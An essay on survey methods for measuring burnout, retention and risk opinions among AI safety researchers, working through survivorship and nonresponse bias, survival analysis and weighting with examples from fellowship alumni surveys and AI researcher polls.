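Suppose 100 people entered the field, 20 have since left, and 45% of the remaining 80 (36 people) have considered leaving. Then 56 of the original 100 have either left or considered it, so the survey figure of 45% is 11 points too low as a description of everyone who entered. The formula for the error in a survey of stayers gives the same 11 points when every leaver counts as a yes.

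The loss of 20 leavers is an assumption, though some training programmes have measured how many of their alumni stay. The example also does not account for why people left. If five of the 20 never wanted to go and left only because a grant ran out, 51 of the 100 have considered leaving of their own accord.

Burnout among all entrants is harder to estimate, because people can leave without having burned out. If 59% of the 80 stayers report burnout, that is about 47 people. The total among all 100 entrants is then between about 47, if no leaver was burned out, and 67, if all 20 were.

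The analysis so far assumes that respondents are typical of people still in the field, and there is good reason to doubt that. Clearer Thinking advertised its survey as being about the "psychological challenges" of the work, so people who were struggling may have been more likely to respond than people who were happy in their jobs. Rethink Wellbeing's *EA Mental Health & Productivity Survey 2026*, which covers much the same community, invited people "thriving, struggling, or somewhere in between", probably to avoid this problem.

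The keenness of distressed people makes the survey figure too high, and the loss of leavers makes it too low. It is possible to work out when the two errors cancel. Suppose that the true share of all entrants who have left or considered leaving is 45%, the same as the survey figure. With 20 people gone, only 25 of the remaining 80 can have considered it, and the other 55 have not. To turn 25 against 55 into the 45 against 55 that the survey found, people who had considered leaving must have been 45/25, or 1.8, times as likely to answer as those who hadn't. If d is the number who have left out of 100, the general rule is

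r = 45 / (45 − d)

| Entrants who have left, out of 100 | How many times as likely to answer people who have considered leaving must be for the errors to cancel |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 3 |
| 40 | 9 |

The survey overstates how many entrants have left or thought about leaving if the real ratio is higher than the one in the table, and understates it if the ratio is lower. A ratio of 1.8 seems quite possible for a survey with this title, but a ratio of 9 does not, so the direction of the error depends heavily on how many people have left. The ratio could even be below 1, because exhausted people may be the least willing to spend fifteen minutes on an optional form. Nobody has measured the ratio or the number of leavers for this group, so even the direction of the total error is unknown.

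### The comparison with early-career academia

The results started an argument on the EA Forum about whether AI safety is an unusually distressing field. One commenter compared them with studies of doctoral students and postdocs, which a chatbot had found, and the numbers looked similar. In a survey of about 7,600 postdocs by the journal Nature, 51% had considered leaving science because of their mental health, while 45% in Greenberg's survey had considered cutting back or leaving. Among 302 Australian doctoral students, 42% had frequent imposter thoughts, compared with 60% in Greenberg's survey. The commenter suggested that long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers might explain much of the distress in AI safety. The commenter added that people in the field might prefer to blame the pressure of saving the world because that explanation flatters them.

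Another commenter replied that academia was a poor comparison because young academics are badly paid and compete for too few posts, whereas AI safety has plenty of money. If people in a well-funded field are as unhappy as postdocs, the subject itself may be adding to their distress. The first commenter answered that a well-funded field can still offer insecure jobs, and that many people in AI safety live from one short fellowship or grant to the next. Nobody has published figures on how many have stable posts.

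Both sides compared answers to different questions. Ranking work–life balance among one's top five concerns, as 78% of doctoral students did in another Nature survey, is different from having difficulty switching off. Both sides also compared only people who had stayed. Suppose that 20% of entrants had left AI safety and 40% had left postdoctoral research. The share who had left or considered it would then be 56% in the first group and 71% in the second, so the 6-point gap between the survey figures would grow to 15 points. A better test would compare safety researchers who have permanent jobs with those on short grants, or safety researchers at an AI company with colleagues there who do other research. Longer grants and better managers would help if the cause is an ordinary labour-market problem, but would do less for someone who lies awake thinking about extinction.

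### Three public resignations

Asking the people who left would remove much of this guesswork. Those who announced their departure are the easiest to find. In an open letter in February 2026, Mrinank Sharma gave other reasons for leaving Anthropic besides wanting to write and study poetry. According to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*, Sharma wrote that he had achieved what he hoped to at the company, that several connected crises threatened the world, and that he had seen how hard it is to act on one's values. A researcher sorting leavers by their main reason could put him in any of at least three categories.

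Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week and explained why in the New York Times. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reported that she had spent two years there working on safety policy and on how the company built and priced its models, and that she objected to ads in ChatGPT. Jacob Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months when he quit in September over the race between AI companies, so an annual staff survey would have had about a one in three chance of including him.

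None of the three is reported to have left because of burnout, although it was among the most common problems in the survey. Burned-out people probably leave without writing a public letter, as do people whose grants run out, though they may instead seldom leave.

Fame makes the selection stronger. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the audiences for such announcements. Coxon's had at least 100 million views, while Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI, which Lichtenberg calls nearly identical, had 6.1 million and Sharma's had about 1 million. Coxon's therefore received about 93% of the combined views. Lichtenberg attributed the difference largely to timing, since public anger about data centres had grown over the summer, and partly to popular posts attracting more attention because they are popular. Neither factor depends on how many other leavers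 share Coxon's reasons.

### Why other leavers keep quiet

Money is one reason, since most people who leave an AI company after several years own shares in it and could lose money by criticizing it publicly. Staff at these companies receive part of their pay as equity, which becomes theirs (vests) only after they have worked there for some time. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his equity there would have vested, and so no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of the company. He still held equity in OpenAI.

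Until 2024 OpenAI also used contracts to keep former staff quiet. Willison (2024) quoted a report by the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement that departing employees were asked to sign. It forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all the equity they had earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo was one of the few who refused. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a list of former staff who might be bound by the terms, found only seven people who had said publicly that they were not.

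Such a clause biases a survey in a way that the response rate doesn't show. Suppose a researcher had written to fifty former OpenAI employees in 2023 and all had replied. Those bound by the agreement could have praised the company, but they could not have criticised it or explained why they didn't, so the researcher could not have known which of them had left contented and which had been silenced. Interviews from that period are therefore poor evidence that people left OpenAI on good terms.

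According to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI released most of its former employees from these terms a week after Piper's report and promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity. An Anthropic co-founder said that Anthropic had never tied such terms to vested equity. It had included them in severance agreements, however, and began to remove them that summer.

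The Information reported that the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted whistleblowing policies. These rules cover people who report wrongdoing. They offer little to a former employee who wants to criticize their manager in a survey but may need that manager's reference. The field is also small enough that their next employer or funder may well be a friend of the last one.

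### Asking people who knew the leavers

If leavers can't be found or won't talk, a researcher can ask people who knew them (informants). For *Retention in EA*, Ben West, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, did this in early 2021 to study effective altruism. He asked colleagues to tell him who knew most about why people stay or leave, then asked some of those they named for more names. He spoke to about 20 people, mostly organisers of local groups outside universities, for 30 to 60 minutes each.

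Eleven of them mentioned, without prompting, that people leave because they can't find a way to contribute. Nine named a poor cultural fit, a disagreement over causes or a personal conflict. Seven named a big life event, such as a move or a new child, after which someone stepped back for a while and never returned. Five named burnout or mental health. Several added that people rarely leave for a single reason.

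These are counts of informants, so they can't be converted into shares of leavers. Eleven organisers may have been thinking of eleven different people, or fifty, or the same two. Informants also know about some reasons for leaving better than others. Everybody in a local group hears about a new baby, but a member who is burned out may say only that they are busy. Burnout could therefore be a common reason for leaving even though it comes last on West's list.

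A reader who had worked on the 2019 survey of effective altruists pointed out that a larger and probably more representative group had answered a similar question in that survey. It received 178 answers about highly involved people who had left. But respondents had to choose from fixed categories, which the reader thought were incomplete and unclear, while West's informants could answer in their own words. The reader also wondered whether anyone knows much about why people leave.

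Informants have another weakness, which a researcher can partly correct. Suppose that ten people left after a quarrel and thirty because their funding ended. Quarrels get around, so six informants know about each of them, but only one informant knows about each person whose funding ended. The informants will make 60 reports of quarrels and 30 of lost funding. Quarrels then seem to explain two-thirds of departures, when the true share is a quarter. If the researcher also learns how many informants knew about each leaver, each report can be divided by that number:

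60/6 = 10 and 30/1 = 30

The correct totals come back. Leavers whom no informant knew about remain missing, because there is no report to divide.

### Exit interviews

An employer can reach nearly all its leavers by interviewing them in their last week, but the answers are less reliable, since a person who needs a reference will usually prefer to give a harmless explanation. Zarandona and Camuso tested this in 1985 by asking former employees about their reasons again, 18 months after they had left. The share who blamed pay and benefits fell from 38% in the exit interviews to 12% in the follow-up, while the share who blamed their supervisors rose from 4% to 24%.

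The later answers may not be more accurate than the earlier ones. People may come to resent a manager more in hindsight or forget how much a pay rise mattered at the time, and those with a grievance may be more likely to reply to a follow-up. But a sixfold rise in complaints about supervisors is hard to explain by memory alone, and the most obvious change is that the former employees had less to lose by complaining.

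In AI safety, a departing researcher could give a harmless explanation such as "my grant ended" or "I had a better offer". An outsider who asked again a year later, and promised not to pass names to the former employer, might instead hear complaints about a manager. Independent researchers on grants have no employer to give them an exit interview. Their funder could ask why they are stopping, but those who hope for another grant also have a reason to be polite.

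## Where fellowship alumni go

Fellowships and other training programmes keep lists of the people they admit. For a study of careers, such a list is a much better sampling frame than a list of current staff, because it records a whole entry cohort before anyone knows who will stay in the field. Someone who spent three months on AI safety research and then joined a bank is on the same list as someone who now runs a research team. A survey that uses the list can invite both, although the person who left may not respond.

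This works only if the list includes everyone who started the programme. A list of people who completed it omits those who quit partway, who are probably more likely than the rest to leave the field.

The training programme MATS has published several sets of figures about its alumni. It places about 120 fellows per cohort with about 100 mentors. The fellows do research for ten to twelve weeks, and most then stay for an extension of several months.

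### What a half-answered survey can show

MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024 and 72 responded, a response rate of 46%, which implies about 157 alumni in all. Of the respondents, 56 (78%) were working on alignment and 16 were doing something else. The survey doesn't show what the other 85 or so alumni were doing, because they didn't respond.

These numbers put limits on the true share without any assumption about the 85. If none of them worked on alignment, the share was 56/157, or 36%. If all of them did, it was 141/157, or 90%. In general, if a is the response rate and s is the share among people who answered, the true share lies between

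a × s and a × s + (1 − a)

The gap between the two limits is always 1 − a, the proportion who didn't answer.

The limits widen quickly in two smaller surveys. In late 2024 MATS surveyed the 36 fellows who had stayed for that year's spring extension. Eighteen answered, and 11 of them were working full time on AI safety. Holton and Yagudin assessed AI Safety Camp at the request of its organisers. The camp is a part-time programme that puts newcomers into small research teams. Only 24 of its 249 past participants answered, and 17 of them worked on AI safety or had a side project in it.

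| Survey | Answers | In the field, among those who answered | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni, 2024 | 72 of about 157 | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| MATS extension, 2024 | 18 of 36 | 61% | 31% | 81% |
| Holton and Yagudin, AI Safety Camp | 24 of 249 | 71% | 7% | 97% |

The extremes are very unlikely, since they require either all or none of the non-respondents to be in the field. Dividing the observed odds by the ratio of response rates, as with the opinion surveys, gives more realistic figures. Among MATS alumni who answered in 2024, the odds of working on alignment were 56 to 16, or 3.5. If alumni working on alignment were twice as likely to answer as the others, the true odds were 1.75, a share of 64%. If they were three times as likely, the share was 54%.

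Alumni who are still in the field probably answer the survey more readily. They know the staff, may want to come back as mentors, and have good news to report. The true share in 2024 was therefore probably below 78%, and a figure in the sixties would not be surprising.

A correction MATS added to its report concerns alumni in capabilities work, which means making AI systems more powerful rather than safer. There were three such alumni, two of whom first answered after MATS had closed the data. Adding only those two to the original 72 raises the share in capabilities work from 1.4% (1 of 72) to 4.1% (3 of 74).

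Survey researchers often use late respondents as a guide to nonrespondents, on the theory that someone who took a long time to reply came close to not replying at all. If that holds here, the 85 alumni who didn't reply may include more capabilities researchers than the 72 who did. But the evidence comes from only three people, and its strength depends on how many answers were late. If a tenth of all answers were late and people's jobs had no effect on when they replied, the chance that at least two of the three would be late is about 3%. If a quarter were late, the chance is 16%, and coincidence becomes a reasonable explanation.

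The correction would mean even less if someone had asked the two to fill in the form because of where they worked. Its direction is still plausible, because a person who used a safety fellowship to get a job speeding up AI may not want to tell the fellowship.

### Later figures from MATS

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. A few months later it reported a total of 446 fellows so far, so the response rate was about 28% if MATS invited everyone. MATS warned that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond, and advised treating the results as an upper limit on the programme's impact.

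The published breakdown covers 106 of the respondents. Thirty-three of them belonged to the newest cohort and had just finished the fellowship or were still in its extension, so they had hardly had time to leave the field. They had also had little time to publish, and 36% of them reported a publication since joining, compared with 77% of respondents from earlier cohorts.

The breakdown by employer is too implausible to use. It lists 94% of the 18 respondents from the newest extension at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI models). A few people might reasonably count as both, but a whole group is unlikely to. In its follow-up of the 2024 extension, MATS had found no clear case of a fellow who planned to join a frontier lab and then did so. The text accompanying the breakdown also gives lower figures for safety organisations, from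 50% to a little over 80% depending on the cohort.

The figure people usually quote comes from advertisements for the MATS programme. When inviting applications in 2025, MATS wrote that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. In the advertisement for the summer 2026 cohort, it wrote that about 80% of alumni were doing so, without giving a cut-off date. MATS doesn't explain in either advertisement how it found out what its alumni were doing.

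The 80% isn't directly comparable with the 78% from 2024, because the definition had widened from "alignment" to "AI safety or security". Someone who protects an AI company's models from theft might count under the new wording but not the old.

Dropping the cut-off date also affects the figure. MATS reported that 75 of the 98 fellows in the cohort before the 2025 advertisement were continuing into a six-month extension. These fellows were certainly working on AI safety, since the fellowship had kept them on to do so. If the later figure includes them, they make up about a sixth of all 446 fellows, and only 76% of the others would need to be in the field for the total to reach 80%.

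### Looking people up

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay used public information, rather than a survey, to find out what 647 past and current fellows of nine programmes, including MATS, were doing. Clay chose programmes that could lead directly to a job in the field and left out introductory courses. The sample includes only people who list one of the nine fellowships on LinkedIn.

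The dataset's firmest results are about people who take more than one fellowship. Of the 647 alumni, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty (12.4%) had done one before, and 72 (11.1%) did one afterwards. Those two groups add up to 152, so at least 13 people are in both and did three or more fellowships.

Clay found it surprising, and probably inefficient, that more than a tenth of fellows went on to another programme, since none of the nine programmes is much more advanced than the rest. A commenter thought it reasonable because, if a fellowship is a way to pay for a career change, some people will need three months and others six.

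At ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, 20.2% of fellows did another fellowship afterwards and 9.5% had done one before. At MATS, 6.9% did another afterwards and 15.1% had done one before. Clay concluded that ERA may serve as a feeder for other fellowships, while people often reach MATS later. That may be right, but MATS also keeps most of its fellows on for an extension, so those who need another six months can stay there instead of moving to another programme. The extension probably doesn't appear in the data as a second fellowship.

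Both percentages are probably too low. The dataset includes people who were still in their fellowship and so could not yet have done a later one. Clay also expected fellows to leave less competitive programmes off their profiles, which would hide some earlier fellowships.

Clay also estimated that about 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. Clay produced this number quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and personal judgement to decide who counted, and told a reader who asked that there was no formal definition. Several readers were surprised that the figure was so high. Clay expected it to be roughly right but asked people to treat it as an indication rather than a conclusion.

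The MATS and Clay figures are similar, but they don't independently confirm each other, because MATS fellows make up about a third of the people counted in Clay's figure (218 of 647). Both figures may also be too high for similar reasons.

### What surveys and profiles each lose

A survey misses alumni who don't answer, and a search of online profiles misses those who have no profile or don't mention the fellowship. The search also misclassifies people whose profiles are out of date. Someone who works in AI safety benefits from listing a well-known safety fellowship, while someone who has become a management consultant may delete it to save space.

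Suppose 70 of a programme's 100 alumni are still in the field. If 80% of those 70 list the fellowship on their profiles but only 50% of the 30 leavers do, a search finds 56 stayers and 15 leavers, and 79% appear to have stayed. If five of those 15 leavers have not updated their profiles since their last safety job, they are counted as stayers and the figure rises to 86%. A programme that kept 70% of its alumni in the field could therefore report 80% or more.

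Researchers can solve the first problem by starting from the programme's own list of names and looking up everyone on it, whether or not they advertise the connection. Holton and Yagudin did this for AI Safety Camp to check their survey. Four of the 24 respondents (17%) said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If none of the non-respondents would have said the same, the share was 4 of 249, or 1.6%.

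Their team then researched the careers of 101 participants from three earlier camps. Twenty-one had first published work on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project. Thirteen of those already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people (8%) who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. Holton and Yagudin trusted this figure most, and it is about half the figure from the survey.

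The look-ups miss alumni who don't publish. Someone who went into AI policy and writes confidential memos for a ministry is counted as if the camp had had no effect. A list of publications also can't show why a person changed career. Holton and Yagudin acknowledged that several of the eight may have been on their way into the field anyway.

Both methods depend on what counts as AI safety. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the alumni, around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. Some of them probably work on making models more capable, and others may test models for dangerous behaviour under another job title. Reclassifying the whole group would shift the retention figure by 4.5 percentage points. The 71% from the AI Safety Camp survey includes people whose only involvement was a side project, so it isn't comparable with MATS's figures.

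### Retention year by year

A single retention figure for all alumni also mixes people who finished last month with people who finished four years ago. Suppose 15% of alumni leave the field each year, and a growing programme trained 50 people three years ago, 100 two years ago and 200 one year ago. The number still in the field is

50 × 0.85³ + 100 × 0.85² + 200 × 0.85 = 273

Of the 350 alumni, 78% remain, but only 61% of the oldest cohort do. If the programme had trained the same number of people every year, the same rate of leaving would have left 73% overall. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026, according to its announcement of its first autumn fellowship, so recent fellows may make up an even larger share of its future figures.

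It would be more useful to know what share of alumni are still in the field one, two and three years after their fellowship. Clay listed this as an open question that the dataset could help answer. But researchers can't observe everyone for three years, because some alumni finished too recently and others stop replying, so the data on their careers are censored.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they study how long patients live after a treatment, and they handle it with methods called survival analysis. Suppose 100 people enter AI safety. Ten leave during the first year. At the end of that year, the researcher loses track of 30 of the remaining 90, who are still in the field. Of the 60 the researcher can still track, 12 leave during the second year.

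Reporting that 22 of the 100 have left and 78% remain assumes that none of the 30 unobserved people left in the second year. Excluding those 30 leaves 48 stayers out of 70, or 69%, but this ignores that all 30 stayed through the first year.

Survival analysis uses each person for exactly as long as someone was observing them. During the first year, 90 of 100 stayed, a rate of 0.9. During the second, 48 of 60 stayed, a rate of 0.8. To be in the field after two years, a person has to get through both, so estimated retention is

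0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, or 72%

In general, call the number of people under observation at the start of each year n (those "at risk" of leaving) and the number of them who leave during it d. Then

retention after t years = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

This is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Researchers usually calculate it by month or by day because they lose track of people throughout the year.

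The estimate assumes that people who can no longer be traced leave the field at the same rate as those who can. At a 20% rate, six of the 30 missing people left, which brings the total to 28 leavers and retention to 72% again. If all 30 had left, retention would be 48%, and if none had, 78%.

Whether it is reasonable to assume that missing alumni behave like the others depends on why they are missing. If they entered a year later, so that their second year hasn't happened yet, there is usually no reason to expect them to behave differently, unless jobs have become much easier or harder to find. If they stopped answering emails, the assumption is suspect, because leaving the field is one of the main reasons to stop answering. The newest fellows in the 2025 MATS survey have no data for later years because they started recently, but many of the 85 alumni who did not answer in 2024 may have left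 the field.

### People whom researchers find late

Researchers often add people to a study after it has begun. Suppose that at the start of year three, a researcher finds 40 more people on the staff pages of AI safety organisations. They all entered the field two years ago, at the same time as the original 100, so it seems natural to add them to the data from the beginning.

Counting the 40 people found on staff pages as at risk of leaving in their first two years would be a mistake, because the researcher could not have found anyone who left in that time. Including them would make the first-year retention rate 130/140 and the second-year rate 88/100, raising two-year retention from 72% to 82%.

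The researcher should count the 40 as at risk only from the day they were found. From then on they are as informative as anyone else, because if one of them leaves in year three, the researcher will see it. Suppose 11 of the 88 people under observation leave that year.

| Year | At risk at the start | Left during the year | Stayed | Retention since entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
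| 2 | 60 | 12 | 80% | 72% |
| 3 | 88 (48 original, 40 found late) | 11 | 87.5% | 63% |

Statisticians call this late entry, or left truncation. It lets analysts use current staff lists without the length-biased sampling that normally distorts them. They can use such a list to estimate how many researchers with two years' experience leave in their third year, but not how many newcomers leave in their first.

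A study of public profiles can make the same error as one that samples from staff pages. If people who leave the field tend to delete a fellowship from their profiles, the alumni who still list it three years later are disproportionately people who stayed. A programme's original list of names avoids this because it dates from the day people entered.

### Who is on no alumni list

Many people in AI safety never did a fellowship, so alumni lists omit them. Some went straight from a doctorate or a software job to an AI company, some were working on the subject before the programmes existed, and some taught themselves and got a grant. Alumni lists also omit rejected applicants and academics who do safety work but call it something else. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its tenth cohort, in summer 2026, and made about 120 offers, so its alumni list covers roughly one in eighteen of that cohort's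 applicants.

Combining the alumni lists of several programmes would add many names. Nearly four-fifths of the people in Clay's dataset had apparently done only one fellowship, so the lists don't overlap much. But even a complete set of alumni lists would leave out people whom AI companies hired directly.

It would therefore be wrong to apply the 80% figure to the whole field, even if it were exactly right for fellows. An engineer hired into a permanent, well-paid safety job might stay longer than the average fellow. Someone who taught themselves at weekends and never found funding would probably give up sooner. These differences might cancel out, but nobody has the data to check.

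### Whether staying means having a job

Alumni counted as "still in the field" may have a permanent post at a research institute or a three-month grant that is about to end. The follow-up of the 2024 MATS extension is one of the few sources that distinguish between these situations. Of the 18 people who answered about five months after the extension ended, six were doing independent research, four were doing a PhD, and three had no paid position. MATS described those three cases as a partial failure of its arrangements for helping people move on.

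Eleven of the 18 were working full time on AI safety. If that number includes all six independent researchers, only five people had other full-time safety work, and some of those five may have been PhD students. The 18 had also passed an extra round of selection. Fifty fellows had applied for the extension, and the 36 who got in needed a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and their own funding.

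When MATS asked extension fellows about their plans, many who were considering independent research worried about its stability. A few wondered whether rejoining MATS might be their best realistic option.

The retention rate also depends on how researchers define leaving. If they count people as leavers after three months without a post, all three people without paid work have left. With a six-month threshold, none of the three would count yet, and they might never count if they found a grant in the meantime. In a group of 18, this choice changes the retention rate by 17 percentage points.

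Extensions let people stay in the field for a long time on temporary posts. MATS reported that about three-quarters of fellows continue for six to twelve months after the initial twelve weeks. Someone could do the fellowship and a full year's extension, move to a three-month fellowship elsewhere, and then live on a six-month grant. A survey at any point in those two years would correctly count them as working on AI safety, although none of their posts lasted longer than a year.

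## People who never entered AI safety

Some people who never entered AI safety are AI researchers who could have worked on it but chose something else. Others applied and were rejected. Neither group appears on the staff lists of safety organisations or the alumni lists of fellowships, but surveyors could find the researchers through their papers and the applicants through the application forms held by the programmes that rejected them.

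### Lists built from AI papers

A list of people who have written AI papers contains many researchers who never considered working on safety, along with some who do.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes how the Berkeley research group AI Impacts built a list of AI researchers for a survey in October 2023. The group collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences and in one journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. The invitation offered $50, because a pilot had shown that payment substantially raised the response rate, and 2,778 people (15%) answered. About 15% of the people on the list had no working address and so never had a chance to respond. They probably include many who had changed jobs, since a university address often stops working when its owner leaves.

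For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues used the same list in May 2024 to ask whether AI systems could have feelings and perceptions. They wrote to 10,550 authors chosen at random. The invitation reached 9,407 of them, and 582 (6.2%) answered.

A team at University College London (UCL) built a much longer list for a survey in June and July 2024. They started from an online archive where researchers post papers before peer review, and found 165,226 people who had posted AI papers there between January 2020 and February 2024. They invited a random sample of 99,516 and analysed 4,260 responses (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*).

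The number of years a list covers affects who is on it. Suppose 1,000 researchers publish every year and another 1,000 publish one year in four. A list based on a single year will contain all of the first 1,000 but only about 250 of the others, so occasional authors will make up 20% of the list even though they are half of the group. A four-year list will contain everyone, but more of its addresses will be out of date.

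### What AI authors think of safety research

Grace and colleagues found that 70% of the authors in their 2023 survey wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The survey also described the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

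Many researchers who stay out of AI safety seem to accept that it deals with a real problem. They may think that other work is more useful for now, or that the problem is too hard to make progress on. Some may have had a better offer elsewhere.

The researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed put the danger lower than people in AI safety do. Their median estimate was a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, compared with the 25% chance of extinction or disempowerment at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security. Wording and the years between the surveys may explain part of the gap. But when Grace and colleagues asked about extinction in three different ways, the medians were all 5% or 10%, so wording alone probably doesn't explain a fivefold difference.

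Opinions may have changed since. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 authors of AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026. About 22% said that artificial general intelligence already exists, and nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which probably covers the same survey, reported that more than half wanted to slow or stop such development. The two figures are compatible because the larger one includes people who want to stop it. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on a figure near one half.

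### Whether worried researchers answer more often

AI Impacts is known for its interest in existential risk, so researchers who share that interest may be more willing to answer its surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues mention this focus, but their main objection is to the questions. In their view, asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They asked instead, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the answers named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation.

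This result is consistent with the 2023 survey, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. A separate category for alignment and control received 4%, and smaller ones covered disempowerment, advanced AI and unspecified safety fears. Together with existential risk, these categories total at most 12%, since an answer could fall into more than one. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, pointed out in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that more people worried about control or alignment than named existential risk.

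AI Impacts has defended its survey partly by comparing response rates. Its *FAQ* gives a rate of 15% for its own survey and 4% for UCL's, but the UCL team reports 7.6%. The 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and the 4% counts only the answers the team analysed. On the UCL team's definition, AI Impacts' rate would be nearly 18%, because 3,270 people opened its survey.

| Survey | Invitations | Answers analysed | Finished the questionnaire |
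|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 (15.0%) | 2,650 (14.4%) |
| Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 | 9,407 | 582 (6.2%) | 502 (5.3%) |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 (4.3%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |

The first two rows exclude invitations that bounced. If 8% of UCL's invitations also bounced, as AI Impacts' did, its response rate rises from 4.3% to 4.7%. AI Impacts got a much better response by any measure. But Dreksler and colleagues wrote to people on the same list, offered the same $50 and got less than half AI Impacts' response rate. Their questionnaire took about 30 minutes, roughly twice as long as AI Impacts', and it went to people AI Impacts had contacted only seven months earlier.

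A higher response rate leaves less room for bias but doesn't show whether worried people answered more often. As other evidence, AI Impacts reports that its invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit over the questions about extinction. Only 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought gave a median 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, the same as the whole sample.

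The last result shows that the 5% figure stays the same without campaigners, so it is hard to argue that they produced it. There could still be a milder bias among people with no special interest in the subject. Those who open an email about the future of AI may expect it to have bigger effects, good and bad, than those who delete the email.

A fairly small response bias could have raised the median estimate in the 2023 survey. In that survey, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%, so the odds that a respondent held such an estimate were 58 to 42, or about 1.4. As with the opinion surveys of the safety field, dividing these odds by the ratio of response rates gives the odds among everyone invited. If people with such estimates were more than 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, they were a minority of those invited, and the true median was below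 5%. Differences of that size do occur. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate and made up about a tenth of those invited, so men were about 1.6 times as likely to respond as women.

Some sceptics refuse to take part because they disapprove of the survey. AI Impacts ran a tiny informal poll suggesting that they could make up about 10% of non-respondents, though it thought this unlikely. If the poll was right, that would be about 1,570 people. Even if all of them would have given an estimate below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, 53% of everyone invited would still have given at least 5%, and the median would not have changed.

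Other differences in who responds push the estimate up or down. AI Impacts found that women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People whose first degree was from Asia were also less likely to respond than average, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate made the published figures too low.

UCL's 3% figure is less sensitive to this kind of bias. If the people most worried about existential risk were half as likely as others to answer, the true figure would be about 7%, still a small minority. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people willing to answer such questions are unlikely to be typical of AI researchers.

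Thousands of people have signed public letters about the dangers of AI. A surveyor could test the disagreement directly by checking which invited authors had signed one and comparing their response rate with that of the others. Signatories are only the most outspoken of the worried researchers, but their opinion is known whether or not they answer the survey.

### Staff who do not publish

Lists of authors leave out company staff who don't publish, which is their most important omission. Companies do much of the work on the most advanced AI systems in secret, and an engineer who has trained such systems for five years may have no papers. The UCL team chose its archive partly because company researchers use it, yet 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that researchers' opinions may become harder to hear as AI research moves into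 companies. Dreksler and colleagues suggest studying the developers of the most advanced systems separately.

Karanam reports that about 3% of researchers in both academia and industry were most worried about existential risk. But the industry respondents were people whose employers had let them publish, and staff on secret projects may think differently.

If a fifth of AI researchers never publish, even a perfect survey of those who do could only narrow the share of all AI researchers who hold a given opinion to a 20-point range.

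### Weighting by response rate

Weighting can correct for a difference in response rates between two groups. Suppose a list of 1,000 authors includes 200 who are interested in AI safety and 800 who are not. If 30% of the interested authors and 10% of the others respond, the survey has 60 interested respondents and 80 others. If 80% of the interested respondents and 40% of the others say they are concerned about AI, then 48 + 32 = 80 of the 140 respondents are concerned, or 57%.

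That figure is too high because interested authors are 43% of the respondents but only 20% of the list. Each of them stands for 1/0.3, or 3.3, people on the list, and each of the others stands for 1/0.1, or 10. Weighting the answers accordingly gives

(48 × 3.33 + 32 × 10) / (60 × 3.33 + 80 × 10) = 480 / 1,000 = 48%

The weighted share of concerned respondents is the sum of w × y divided by the sum of w, where y is 1 for a respondent who is concerned and 0 for one who isn't, and w is 1 divided by the response rate in that respondent's group.

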